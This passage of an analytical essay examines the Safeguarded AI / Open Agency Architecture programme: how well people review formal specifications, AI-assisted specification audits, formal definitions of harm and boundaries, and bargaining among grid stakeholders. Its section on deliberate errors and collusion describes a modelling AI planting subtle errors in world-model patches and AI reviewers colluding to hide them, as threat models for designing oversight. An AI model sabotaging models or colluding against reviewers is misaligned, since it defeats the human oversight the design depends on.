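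In his 2022 post, Dalrymple anticipated the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hoped the best formal descriptions would turn out to be "shockingly compact" and that AI assistants could help. He also pointed to Google, where, he wrote, at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code.

Google's example shows that an organisation can review text on this scale. It is weaker evidence that review finds the errors, because Google also runs its code, and engineers fix what reviewers missed when tests fail or users complain. The grid model's description of a once-in-a-decade storm gets almost no such correction before someone relies on it.

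The reviewers' accuracy therefore matters at least as much as their number. Suppose 1% of the two million patches contain a serious error, and each reviewer independently misses half of the errors. Then 2,500 of the 20,000 errors would get past all three reviewers.

### How well people read formal statements

Engineers often write requirements for autonomous machines in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Its operators G ("always") and F ("at some point") each take a time interval. Two formulas about the grid's frequency, with times in seconds, show how much can depend on their order:

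G[0,60] F[0,10] (frequency ≥ 49.8)

F[0,10] G[0,60] (frequency ≥ 49.8)

The upper formula allows the frequency to drop below 49.8 hertz repeatedly during the next minute, as long as each dip lasts no more than ten seconds. The lower one requires the frequency to recover to at least that level within ten seconds and then stay there for a full minute.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can use such formulas to check a system. It gave 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, a starting position in a capture-the-flag board game and an STL specification for the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, or whether some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage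 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually made the more dangerous error of missing that a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. People preferred a version that spelled out the symbols in English, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

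A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested a standard teaching method with 55 people, who were given a simpler choice between "valid" and "invalid". Before answering, some participants had to draw either three winning routes to approve a specification or one losing route to reject it. For one group, software also checked that each route obeyed the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Drawing routes made no significant difference, with or without the software's feedback.

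Most of these participants were members of the public who had just had a short tutorial, whereas the architecture would use experts reading about their own fields. Their expertise would probably help, but research on trained readers isn't very reassuring. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists who had learned Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to real things, as a grid model does throughout, these readers tended to fall back on everyday reasoning about them.

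The experiments also weaken the hope for compact descriptions. Dalrymple bases this hope on "natural abstractions", high-level concepts such as temperature that very different minds would find useful. He is probably right about much of engineering, where the equation for a cable heating up under load, for example, is short. But the specifications in the board game had only 17 to 49 symbols, and their length had no significant effect on accuracy, so even a short formula can be easy to misread. Other parts of the world may not have compact descriptions. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

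Reviewers' approval isn't enough to show that a specification is sound. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes specifications for existing programs, 17 graduate students rated its output about as highly as the reference versions for clarity and capturing what the program was meant to do. But people who tend to approve whatever they read could give the same ratings to a specification with a serious gap.

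### Letting software choose the examples

People seem to audit better when software finds a revealing case and asks them to judge it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a tool that does this for programs. For example, a developer asks for a program that returns the elements two lists share. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the developer whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The answer rules out some candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

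Hurley's participants had to invent their own examples, which may be why the examples didn't help them. The two studies were small and used different tasks, so comparing them gives only weak support to the part of the architecture in which modellers search for trajectories that the model allows but people would find absurd. There is less evidence for line-by-line reading, which Kolly and Segerie also expect.

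Similar tools exist for temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations into signal temporal logic (STL) and describes an STL Debugger, which generates examples of what a formula allows. The researchers found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

Software can also find gaps that experts overlook. In an example from Lahiri, expert reviewers had labelled a specification for the same shared-elements task "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, but an empty result always meets those conditions. An automated test exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification still accepted them.

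Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, used AI agents to check the specifications of 52 textbook algorithms, which AI had also written. For each algorithm, an agent took a tiny input with an obvious answer and tried to prove from the specification alone that the program must return that answer. Eight specifications had significant gaps. One, for a table that stores data, allowed a program to reject every new entry even when the table was empty. Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests could have missed gaps in the other 44.

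Specifications written by people can be worse than those written by AI. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with formal specifications by human experts. The agents found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent's own specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, though this figure relies on the agents' judgment, which the researchers inspected.

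This is much better evidence for AI assistance than Dalrymple had in 2022. He warned that reading a language model's explanation can't replace understanding the formal statement, because such explanations are often untrue. That warning still applies to explanations, but it applies less to counterexamples, because a reviewer can check that, say, an empty list satisfies the specification without trusting the AI that found the example. Sosso and colleagues asked their agents to support each claim of an error with an argument or a counterexample.

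A system can pass a check and still be faulty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) considers how this can happen when AI writes a program's specification. The specification may be too weak to expose the fault, or the AI may have copied the fault into it. An AI that drafts the households' demands while reading the old controller's code could similarly describe what that controller already does.

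Software cannot answer some questions about whether a specification is correct. In 13 of the CLEVER problems, for example, the English description had more than one reasonable reading. According to Lahiri, only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. A descriptive model is easier to check because people can compare it with what it describes, and this is easiest when the model describes software. *Specula* (2026), a system in which AI agents write formal models of program code without human help, is evidence that a reliable method can use unreliable agents, though these agents only have to model existing code.

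The search for absurd trajectories also cannot find real trajectories that the model leaves out. The checker covers everything the model allows, so including an impossible trajectory only reduces performance, but omitting a real one can invalidate the guarantee. If inverters really trip together in high winds but the model treats their failures as independent, most simulated storms will look normal to an engineer.

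Such a search finds many mistakes, because the model has replaced the truth with something impossible, such as a battery that discharges for nine hours at full power. It would miss pure omissions. To find those, the modellers could collect records of real faults, from this grid and others, and check whether the model allows each one. This would find only omissions that have already caused faults somewhere.

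### Tools for a small team

In the thesis, Ammann hopes that a small human team will be able to steer and audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. The programme seeks tools that let people write models together and move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal statements. Auditing tools would reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Oversight tools would direct reviewers' attention where it matters most and let them trace who or what made each choice. Other tools would help people revise a model and its guarantees as they learn more.

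Existing tools achieve only parts of these aims. CatColab lets people build models together, while TiCoder and the STL Debugger choose examples for simple programs and formulas. Lahiri says richer ways for people and AI to work on specifications remain largely unexplored.

A team of 50 people working for three years has 300,000 hours. If each of two million patches needed three reviews, the team would have three minutes per review. A small team can't read everything, so its guarantee would depend on the software that decides what it reads. For the grid, the same team could spend 20 hours on each review.

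### Deliberate errors and collusion

The errors described so far are accidental, but a powerful optimiser can still exploit them. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post noted that an AI capable of finding the policy would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the model underestimates how often inverters trip together, training will favour controllers that benefit from this mistake, even if no AI intends any harm.

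A modelling AI could also plant an error. It might propose that inverters fail independently, describe this as a standard simplification, and attach real data from calm days. A bad patch like this changes the model that the proof is about, whereas a bad hint to a solver only wastes computing time.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes keeping the modelling assistants at roughly human level and having experts in each field supervise them. This makes it less likely that a patch contains a trick no reviewer could understand. However, planting an error is much easier than finding one, and a saboteur needs to succeed in only one of thousands of patches. A system that has read two million papers can also draw on more knowledge than any single reviewer, even if it reasons no better.

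A second AI could review the first one's patches, but the two might collude. Dalrymple is convinced by Drexler's arguments that people can make this very unlikely. Drexler claims that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that developers can easily create. Dalrymple adds that making collusion unlikely takes careful design and large groups of AI systems. With only two AIs in an unconstrained game, as in some proposals where they debate in front of a human judge, he expects collusion to become nearly certain as they become more capable.

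Large groups of AI reviewers help only if their members behave independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of reporting a planted error. The chance that none of them reports it is 11% with ten independent reviewers and about 0.1% with thirty. If the thirty are copies of one model that respond identically, the chance stays at 80%. The 2024 plan made this problem harder because it called for developers to fine-tune copies of a frontier model for different jobs, including modelling and control. Copies with a common origin might recognise the same useful error without communicating.

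Using models from different developers would reduce this risk. Sosso and colleagues used systems built on models from three companies, and their verdicts on the benchmark were largely stable. But that audit tested whether AI reviewers find honest human mistakes, and none of the specifications came from an AI that was trying to hide something. An operator could test the human and AI reviewers by secretly planting known errors in some patches and counting how many they report. This would measure how well the reviewers catch the kinds of error that the test's designers thought of, provided that the AI reviewers couldn't tell planted errors from real ones.

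ARIA has since cancelled its plan to fine-tune models for the programme, so the tools' users will presumably choose the modelling AI and how capable it should be. Ammann assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but acknowledges that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

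## Writing down what must not happen

Every proof about the grid controller refers to a formal statement of what must not happen. Engineers could write most of that statement from grid operators' rulebooks, but no such rulebook exists for an AI that builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. Dalrymple assumes that people could write one that they understand and that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, an assumption called deontic sufficiency.

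### More than survival, less than everything

In the 2022 post, Dalrymple expects to find a property Q, probably made up of many smaller ones, that fits between two extremes:

everything people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not everyone dies

Each arrow means that any future meeting the condition on its left also meets the one on its right. Q therefore requires less than an ideal future but more than bare survival, which an AI could achieve by keeping a few thousand people alive in a bunker. Dalrymple wants Q to limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones. For example, everyone should keep access to enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

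Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example of someone who knows little about music but can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The limit is easy to measure, and it is cautious, since it also forbids a brief loud chord that would have hurt nobody. But it protects only hearing and does not prevent other harms, such as a loudspeaker falling on the audience.

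### Boundaries as a candidate

Dalrymple's main candidate for Q is a ban on violating boundaries. A boundary here separates the inside of a living system from the outside, as a cell membrane or skin does. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a 2023 collection, quotes his favourite goal for an AI: "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He considers this goal far less ambitious than teaching an AI human values. He also hopes that the concept would keep its meaning when the world model changes, so people would not have to rewrite their demands each time.

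According to Kolly and Segerie, such a ban would cover violence and pandemics, because a knife and a virus both enter the body from outside. It wouldn't cover cancer, which grows inside the body, and an AI that removed tumours uninvited would itself violate a boundary. Dalrymple accepts this gap because Q only has to make an existential catastrophe unlikely.

Much of the mathematics comes from the researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, builds on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens one part of the world off from the rest. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket can't predict the inside any better by also looking at the outside. Critch divides the world into a person's inside V (organs and thoughts), their actions A, their perceptions P, and the environment E. The actions and perceptions together form the boundary. The measure of a crossing from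 outside is:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

V′ and A′ are the inside and the actions one time step later. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how many bits the environment reveals about V′ and A′ to someone who already knows V, A and P. Ordinary speech scores zero because it reaches the brain through the ears, and P already includes what the ears pick up. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures the information that leaves by any route other than a person's actions, such as mind reading. No real person has a perfect boundary, so a usable rule would need a threshold above zero.

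The formula can give a certain killing a lower infiltration score than a possible one. Suppose a hidden device can stop someone's heart without any warning to their senses, and the device is active in half of the model's possible histories. Knowing whether it is active settles whether the person survives, so infiltration is about one bit. If the device is active in every history, the person always dies, so knowing the state of the environment adds no information about their survival and infiltration drops to zero. Researchers could fix this by measuring how changing the environment would affect the person, instead of how the two vary together.

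Critch's second measure handles this case better. It measures how badly a decision rule fits what happens, where the rule predicts a person's next inside state and actions from their current inside state, actions and perceptions. A person who dies stops following their rule, even if the death was certain. The rule also helps to distinguish a violation from a welcome crossing. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opened by following its own rule.

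Neither measure catches manipulation, because a lie reaches the listener through their ordinary senses, and the listener then decides what to do by their usual rule. A commenter under *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an explanation of Critch's work, similarly argued that closing hidden side channels doesn't help much if an attacker can take over a mind through its ordinary inputs.

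Critch compares the scheme to Cartesian frames, an earlier idea from Scott Garrabrant. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each thing its environment could do, and the resulting world in each cell. Critch adds time and splits the agent into its inside and its boundary. Garrabrant would prefer a definition that doesn't depend on time, and Dalrymple agrees that Critch's use of a single clock with discrete steps for the whole world is inadequate. One problem is that the length of a step can change whether something counts as infiltration. If the steps are long, a bullet passes straight from the environment into the body, but if they are short, it spends at least one step in the skin, where it may count as part of the boundary and therefore not as infiltration.

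In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, Dalrymple said he wanted boundaries to formalise bans on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy, and perhaps even on excluding them from cooperation. He gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a tumour. Without "boundary protocols" that allow for consent, an overzealous protector would block the operation. He didn't yet see how to write such protocols mathematically. The example also shows that a plain ban on crossing boundaries can't serve as Q, because a future with everything people value would include surgery.

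An AI would also have to find the boundaries. A commenter under the 2023 compilation cites a result by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the sparse connections that create boundaries are ubiquitous in complex systems. This supports the concept, but an AI would find boundaries everywhere and would still have to learn which ones enclose people. The explanation of Critch's work suggests finding boundaries with causal discovery, which infers from data what influences what. Its author asked a researcher in that field whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as "yeah possibly".

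Dalrymple agreed in the dialogue that boundaries wouldn't be sufficient and that clean air and clean water, for example, would probably need their own specifications. Electricity would probably need one too. Someone who freezes during a blackout loses heat through the skin in the ordinary way, so a ban on infiltrating boundaries would do little to protect households that depend on the grid.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

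The first version of Dalrymple's thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), uses harm instead of boundaries in its sample specification, the limit of 1 in 10,000 on harm that would not have happened had the AI done nothing. In slightly simplified notation:

E over ω of [there is a person v with Harmed(v) in World(AIController, ω) and not Harmed(v) in World(DoNothing, ω)] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω specifies everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather and which components fail. Each ω gives two runs of the model, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. The bracket equals 1 if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise. E averages the bracket over ω, which gives the probability of such harm.

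Suppose the grid has 10,000 equally likely futures, and a new controller prevents harm in 100 of them but causes it in two others:

| Number of futures | With the AI controller | Had it done nothing | Counts towards the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,898 | No harm | No harm | No |
| 100 | No harm | Harm | No |
| 2 | Harm | No harm | Yes |

The controller cuts the number of harmful futures from 100 to two in 10,000, but it fails because the probability of harm must be below 1 in 10,000. Even one harmful future would be too many. A controller that does nothing passes with a score of zero, though many surgeries would fail the same test.

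If prevented harms counted in its favour, a powerful optimiser could offset harm to some people by helping others, and the stakeholders would have to agree on how much help makes up for a given harm. Being this strict avoids both problems, but if the stakeholders reject this controller and keep what they have, someone comes to harm in 98 more futures out of every 10,000. People who use the formula should therefore choose the limit for each application instead of copying the thesis's number.

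The formula also understates some harms. It counts futures rather than victims, so injuring a thousand people in one future affects the score no more than injuring one. And because Harmed is either true or false, a home that would have lost power for two hours anyway could lose it for two days without changing the score.

The formula's result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that nobody dispatches any power, the grid collapses and nearly everyone comes to harm in the second run. The AI can then harm hardly anyone by the formula's standard, so almost any controller passes. The operator should instead compare the AI with the controller it would replace.

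The baseline also has to stay fixed over time. A commenter under the 2023 compilation imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. The AI violates no boundary, but people die. The formula would forbid this if the second run is a world that never adopted the AI and both runs continue past the shutdown. If the operator resets the baseline at every renewal, stopping maintenance is the same as doing nothing, and the formula permits it.

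A very detailed model creates another problem. Any controller changes small things, such as the second at which a street light comes on, and these affect who is crossing the road when a car arrives. Over a year in a large region, in practically every future, a car would hit some pedestrian in the AI's run whom it missed in the other run, so even a harmless controller would fail. Dalrymple's thesis avoids some of this by preferring applications in which small initial changes don't overwhelm the predictions. His revised 2024 version adds that the programme's specifications should focus on harm from within the system. A grid model can leave out pedestrians, but it is much harder to decide which effects to leave out for an AI that builds infrastructure all over the planet.

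The 2022 post already proposed scoring only the effects of the AI's own actions, but only initially, while the AI builds that infrastructure. Scoring every violation would also count those that people commit against each other, so the AI would have to prevent them too. In a 2023 message quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple describes a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force, but perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. This is far more demanding than not causing harm, and nobody expects it of a grid controller.

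### What counts as harming someone

Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) that no definition of harm based only on actual outcomes can match people's intuitions. They imagine a disease that half of patients survive without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug. But half of the people the second drug kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first drug harms nobody.

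Their definition therefore compares how well off someone is with how well off they would have been under a default action. Harm is the expected size of any shortfall, which means that two days without power count for more than two hours. A decision-maker then ranks actions by this score:

expected utility − λ × expected harm

The number λ sets how much extra weight to give to harm that the action causes. If each future with harm has a utility of −1, the grid controller gains 98 over doing nothing and causes a harm of 2, so its score is 98 − 2λ. The controller beats doing nothing unless λ is 49 or more, which means counting a harm caused at least 50 times as heavily as a harm prevented. The thesis's formula rejects the controller regardless of how much harm it prevents.

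Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a more elaborate theory of causes. Suppose the controller cuts a village's power just before a failing cable would have done so. A simple comparison shows no harm, because the village would have lost power anyway. Under their definition, the controller can still count as the cause. This matters more in a lawsuit than in a safety proof, since the village loses power either way.

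They also compare the outcome with a default level of well-being, meaning what someone could reasonably expect. If the controller could give the steelworks a discount but doesn't, the steelworks is worse off than it might have been, but not below its default. That result is sensible, but people have to agree on the default first. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, the same researchers show that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers when a decision affects many people.

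Dalrymple's revised thesis refers to that companion paper, replaces "Harmed" with "Injured" as its example of a condition to define, and treats regret and the search for worst cases as further parts of a specification language. Ammann's 2026 thesis still uses a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example. For the grid, the simpler comparison by Richens and colleagues, combined with a hard limit on severe harm, is probably the better starting point. Both accounts explain when an action makes someone worse off, but people still have to specify what "worse off" means.

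### Vague words, loopholes and omissions

Q has to be both precise enough for a proof and broad enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is hard to achieve. The 80-decibel limit is precise but covers only hearing. "Nobody comes to harm" covers nearly everything, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that harm is vague and has disputed edge cases. A comment under the 2024 dialogue raises similar questions about boundaries, including when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone can serve a guest before it becomes a violation.

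One way to deal with vagueness is to count every doubtful case as a violation, which works as long as some useful policy still passes. Another is to train a neural network to recognise harm and use it inside the specification, although a policy could then exploit cases that the network gets wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends defining safety for the whole system instead of for each component. For example, engineers can define when a self-driving car is safe without defining when it has recognised a pedestrian correctly. This is the most useful suggestion for the grid, because the specification only has to define whether a home has power, not whether a demand forecast is correct.

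A precise proxy for harm may work well in normal conditions but stop tracking harm when a powerful system searches for ways to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends writing specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because it then gains nothing by pushing further, at least as far as the specification is concerned. But the grid controller is also trying to keep prices low. If longer blackouts save money, it will use every minute that the specification allows, like the controller that cut off a village for 59 minutes every evening.

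Dalrymple defends formal limits by comparing them to laws, which have defined bad behaviour more and more precisely and, he argues, greatly reduced it. The comparison supports writing limits down, but not relying on them alone. Judges can interpret a law when someone finds a loophole, whereas a proof checker applies Q exactly as written. The people who look for loopholes in laws are also about as clever as those who wrote them, but the system searching for a policy may be far cleverer than the people who wrote Q.

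The commenter who imagined the automated economy thinks that no finite set of rules would ensure humanity's survival. But Q can limit outcomes instead of listing every way to cause a catastrophe. Anything that kills everyone must destroy people's bodies or deprive them of air, water, food or warmth, so limits on those outcomes would cover even methods that nobody has thought of, provided that the world model includes their effects. This makes deontic sufficiency fairly plausible for extinction. It is much less convincing for outcomes in which people stay healthy but permanently lose control of their future, for example because an AI has persuaded them to give it up. Boundaries were supposed to protect autonomy too, but Critch's measures miss manipulation.

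How long people rely on the specification also matters. Kolly and Segerie write that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding limits that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone discovers a better solution, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Suppose the AI's policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of causing a serious harm that nobody listed. The risk is 0.4% over four weeks, but about 65% over 20 years. People could reduce it by adding each new harm to the specification, but only if they survive the harm and can still change the policy. The 2022 post allowed the top-level policy to run for decades, so it needs a much stronger version of the assumption than the one behind Dalrymple's optimism.

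## Combining stakeholders' demands by a bargaining solution

A safety specification rules out bad controllers for the grid, but several may satisfy it, and the parties will want different ones. The steelworks wants cheap power, while households care more about avoiding blackouts. The Open Agency Architecture makes this choice using a bargaining solution, a formula that selects one deal based on what each party would get from every possible deal and from no deal.

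### From preferences to a vote

Elicitors first turn each party's wishes into utilities, numbers whose average over the possible outcomes measures how much the party values an uncertain prospect. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simple way to do this. The stakeholder tells the software which features of a decision matter to them, and it suggests a measure for each. The software gives the features equal weights, places some possible decisions on a line from worst to best, and lets the stakeholder adjust the weights with sliders until the order looks right. Households that name outages and bills could see how much more they would pay for fewer outages. But a weighted sum can mislead if, for example, one ten-hour outage is far worse for someone than ten one-hour outages.

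Stakeholders may also disagree about facts. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie reproduce, Dalrymple says the system would elicit "even differing world-models" from them. The solver can then calculate a policy's value to the steelworks using the steelworks' model, and its value to the households using theirs.

Suppose training has produced three policies, with these utilities:

| Policy | Steelworks | Households |
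|---|---|---|
| Low-price | 10 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 7 |
| High-reserve | 2 | 9 |

Each of these three policies maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. The low-price policy has the highest sum if the steelworks has more than 5/9 of the weight, the high-reserve policy if it has less than 1/3, and the balanced policy in between. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, provided that the parties can also choose between policies at random. A policy worth (8, 4) would never have the highest sum, but the parties wouldn't need it, because a coin toss between the low-price and balanced policies is worth (8, 4.5).

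The lottery needs a source of public randomness, and davidad suggests one like drand, a network whose members jointly publish random numbers. The grid operator could hold a new draw every week, so that over a year each party gets close to the average it agreed to. Repeated draws wouldn't help with a decision that people can make only once.

The standard bargaining solutions assume that a lottery between policies is worth exactly the average of their values, but with credal sets it can be worth more. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to the households in stormy years and 0 in calm ones, and another is worth the reverse. If nobody can put a probability on storms, each policy has a worst-case value of 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 5 in either kind of year. The solver would therefore have to calculate the value of each lottery separately.

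A bargaining solution gives every stakeholder at least their fallback, which is what they get without a deal. The stakeholders' final vote therefore matters most when someone has estimated a fallback wrongly. However, a weighted majority can approve a deal that leaves a small party worse off than before.

### Three rules for dividing the gains

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines a bargaining problem in the standard way, as a set of possible outcomes, each written as a list of the parties' utilities, and a disagreement point d, which lists their utilities if they reach no deal. The solutions below require the set to be convex, and allowing lotteries over outcomes makes it so.

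John Nash proposed the best-known solution in 1950. Among the outcomes that give nobody less than their fallback, it selects the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If the operator would otherwise keep an old controller worth 1 to each party, the low-price policy scores 9 × 1 = 9, the balanced policy 5 × 6 = 30, and the high-reserve policy 1 × 8 = 8. No lottery scores more than 30, so the parties get the balanced policy.

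Now suppose the steelworks builds its own gas turbine, which raises its fallback to 5. The balanced policy scores 1 × 6 = 6 and the low-price policy 5 × 1 = 5, but a lottery between them scores higher. If t is the probability of the balanced policy, the product is (5 − 4t)(1 + 5t), which is highest at t = 0.525. The solution is therefore a 52.5% chance of the balanced policy and a 47.5% chance of the low-price one, worth about 7.9 to the steelworks and 4.6 to the households. The households lose about a third of their utility, even though the policies are the same, because the steelworks now has a better fallback.

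Nash derived his formula from four axioms. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists them and notes that no other solution satisfies them all. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must get equal amounts (symmetry). Changing the zero point or units of someone's utility must not change the deal. Removing an option that the parties weren't going to choose must not change it either (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

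In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a form of monotonicity. Suppose new options raise the most that one party can get at every level of the other's utility, but leave the other's best possible outcome unchanged. The first party must then not end up worse off. In their solution, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any deal acceptable to both. The egalitarian solution instead gives everyone the same absolute gain where possible, and otherwise maximizes the smallest gain.

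| Solution | Both fallbacks 1 | Steelworks' fallback 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 7) | (7.9, 4.6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.7, 6.1) | (7.8, 4.7) |
| Egalitarian | (6.4, 6.4) | (8.2, 4.2) |

All three solutions give a party more when its fallback is better, but other changes affect them differently. Suppose both fallbacks are 1 and engineers withdraw the high-reserve policy, which none of the solutions uses. Nash's result stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky result moves from (6.7, 6.1) to (7.4, 5.3), because the most the households could get is now less than 9. A party could exploit this by proposing extreme policies that it doesn't expect to get.

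Nash's solution has the opposite weakness. Suppose engineers instead find a policy worth (10, 6), which is far better for the households than the old low-price policy. Nash's solution selects it, and the households drop from 7 to 6, so they would have had a reason to oppose the research. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties more than it did before the discovery, about (7.6, 6.9), although with three or more parties it can fail to be Pareto-optimal.

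The egalitarian solution avoids both problems but requires comparing one party's utility with another's. If the households reported the same preferences on a scale ten times as large, even the low-price policy would appear to give them a gain of 10, against 9 for the steelworks, and the solution would select it outright. Somebody would have to decide what counts as an equal gain for a household and a steelworks. The egalitarian solution is therefore a poor choice for a solver that serves parties with little in common.

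More recently, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* found that neither of the other two solutions is consistent with rationality under risk. In the turbine example, for instance, Nash's formula ranks a lottery above both of the policies in it, which no single person who maximised expected utility would do. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) favours a relative utilitarian solution instead. The usual form of this solution scores each party's fallback as 0 and its best acceptable deal as 1, then maximises the sum of the scores. It gives (6, 7) when both fallbacks are 1, but with the turbine it picks the low-price policy, which leaves the households with 2. *Rational Bargaining* deliberately sets aside the value people place on fair procedures, and people sharing a grid may well prefer a fair lottery to a consistent rule that gives one side nearly everything.

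According to Turan and colleagues, Dalrymple has written code for the two-party case using Nash's formula. The formula seems a reasonable default because it doesn't require comparing the parties' utilities, and its result doesn't change when training adds policies that nobody would choose.

### What happens if nobody agrees

For the grid, the disagreement point is fairly easy to establish because engineers can measure how well the old controller works. The 2022 proposal was about AI that could change the whole world, and the alternative to a deal might be a race between developers or governments. Critch similarly argues that two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI may fall back on an arms race if they can't agree on its policy or if the bargaining is too difficult. Each would then have less time to check that its own system is safe.

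A small calculation shows how such a race could affect the terms. Two developers can share benefits worth 10 in any proportion if they agree. If they race, the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing, but a catastrophe may leave both with nothing. The leader has a 70% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Nash's solution gives each party its fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds:

| Situation | Fallbacks (leader, other) | Deal (leader, other) |
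|---|---|---|
| Both expect a 10% risk of catastrophe | 6.3, 2.7 | 6.8, 3.2 |
| Both expect a 50% risk | 3.5, 1.5 | 6.0, 4.0 |
| Leader expects 10%, other expects 50% | 6.3, 1.5 | 7.4, 2.6 |
| Both expect 10%, leader's chance of winning rises to 90% | 8.1, 0.9 | 8.6, 1.4 |

When each party uses its own forecast, the one that worries less gets more. The leader gets 7.4 if only the other developer fears a catastrophe, which is more than it would get under either shared forecast. Both developers therefore have a reason to play down the danger during the talks, even though the procedure is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

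An independent forecast would remove that incentive, but a party that doesn't believe the forecast can leave. If the official estimate of the risk is 50%, the leader's share is 6.0. A leader that privately expects 10% thinks racing is worth 6.3, so it refuses the deal. Dalrymple acknowledges a version of this problem in Kolly and Segerie's post. His argument that decision-makers would join a coalition depends on them believing that the chance of an existential catastrophe is "nontrivial" even if they win the race. He thinks this belief is already widespread among the relevant people, and that others can be persuaded.

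The prospect of a deal can also encourage racing, because the leader gains 1.8 by extending its lead before signing (last row of the table). Fixing the disagreement point early would help, but the developer that is pulling ahead has the least reason to agree to this.

Threats can also change the fallbacks. To account for them, Nash in 1953 added a stage before the bargaining in which each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Those commitments set the disagreement point, and his earlier solution then determines the deal. In the example with a 10% risk, the leader might threaten an embargo that would lower its own fallback by 0.5, to 5.8, and the other developer's by 1.5, to 1.2. The deal then changes from (6.8, 3.2) to (7.3, 2.7). The leader gains without having to carry out the threat, provided the other developer believes the commitment. If both sides make commitments that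 turn out to be incompatible, they may have to carry them out.

In Dalrymple's code, the disagreement point is the "random dictator", in which one party, drawn at random, chooses whatever it likes best. In the three-policy example, this gives an even chance of the low-price or high-reserve policy, worth (6, 5.5), and Nash's solution from that point is about (6.6, 6.3). The steelworks' turbine no longer affects the result, and neither does a threat to obstruct everyone if the talks fail. But a party whose real fallback is better than the resulting deal will still leave. In the race example, a random dictator leads to an equal split, and the leader would rather race, which is worth 6.3 to it, than accept 5.

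A random dictator could work for a grid, where a regulator can stop the parties from leaving. Nobody has that power over an international AI race, so a deal there will have to reflect some of the leader's advantage. The parties could still refuse to count threats and use a common forecast wherever they can agree on one.

### Honesty, seats and people not yet born

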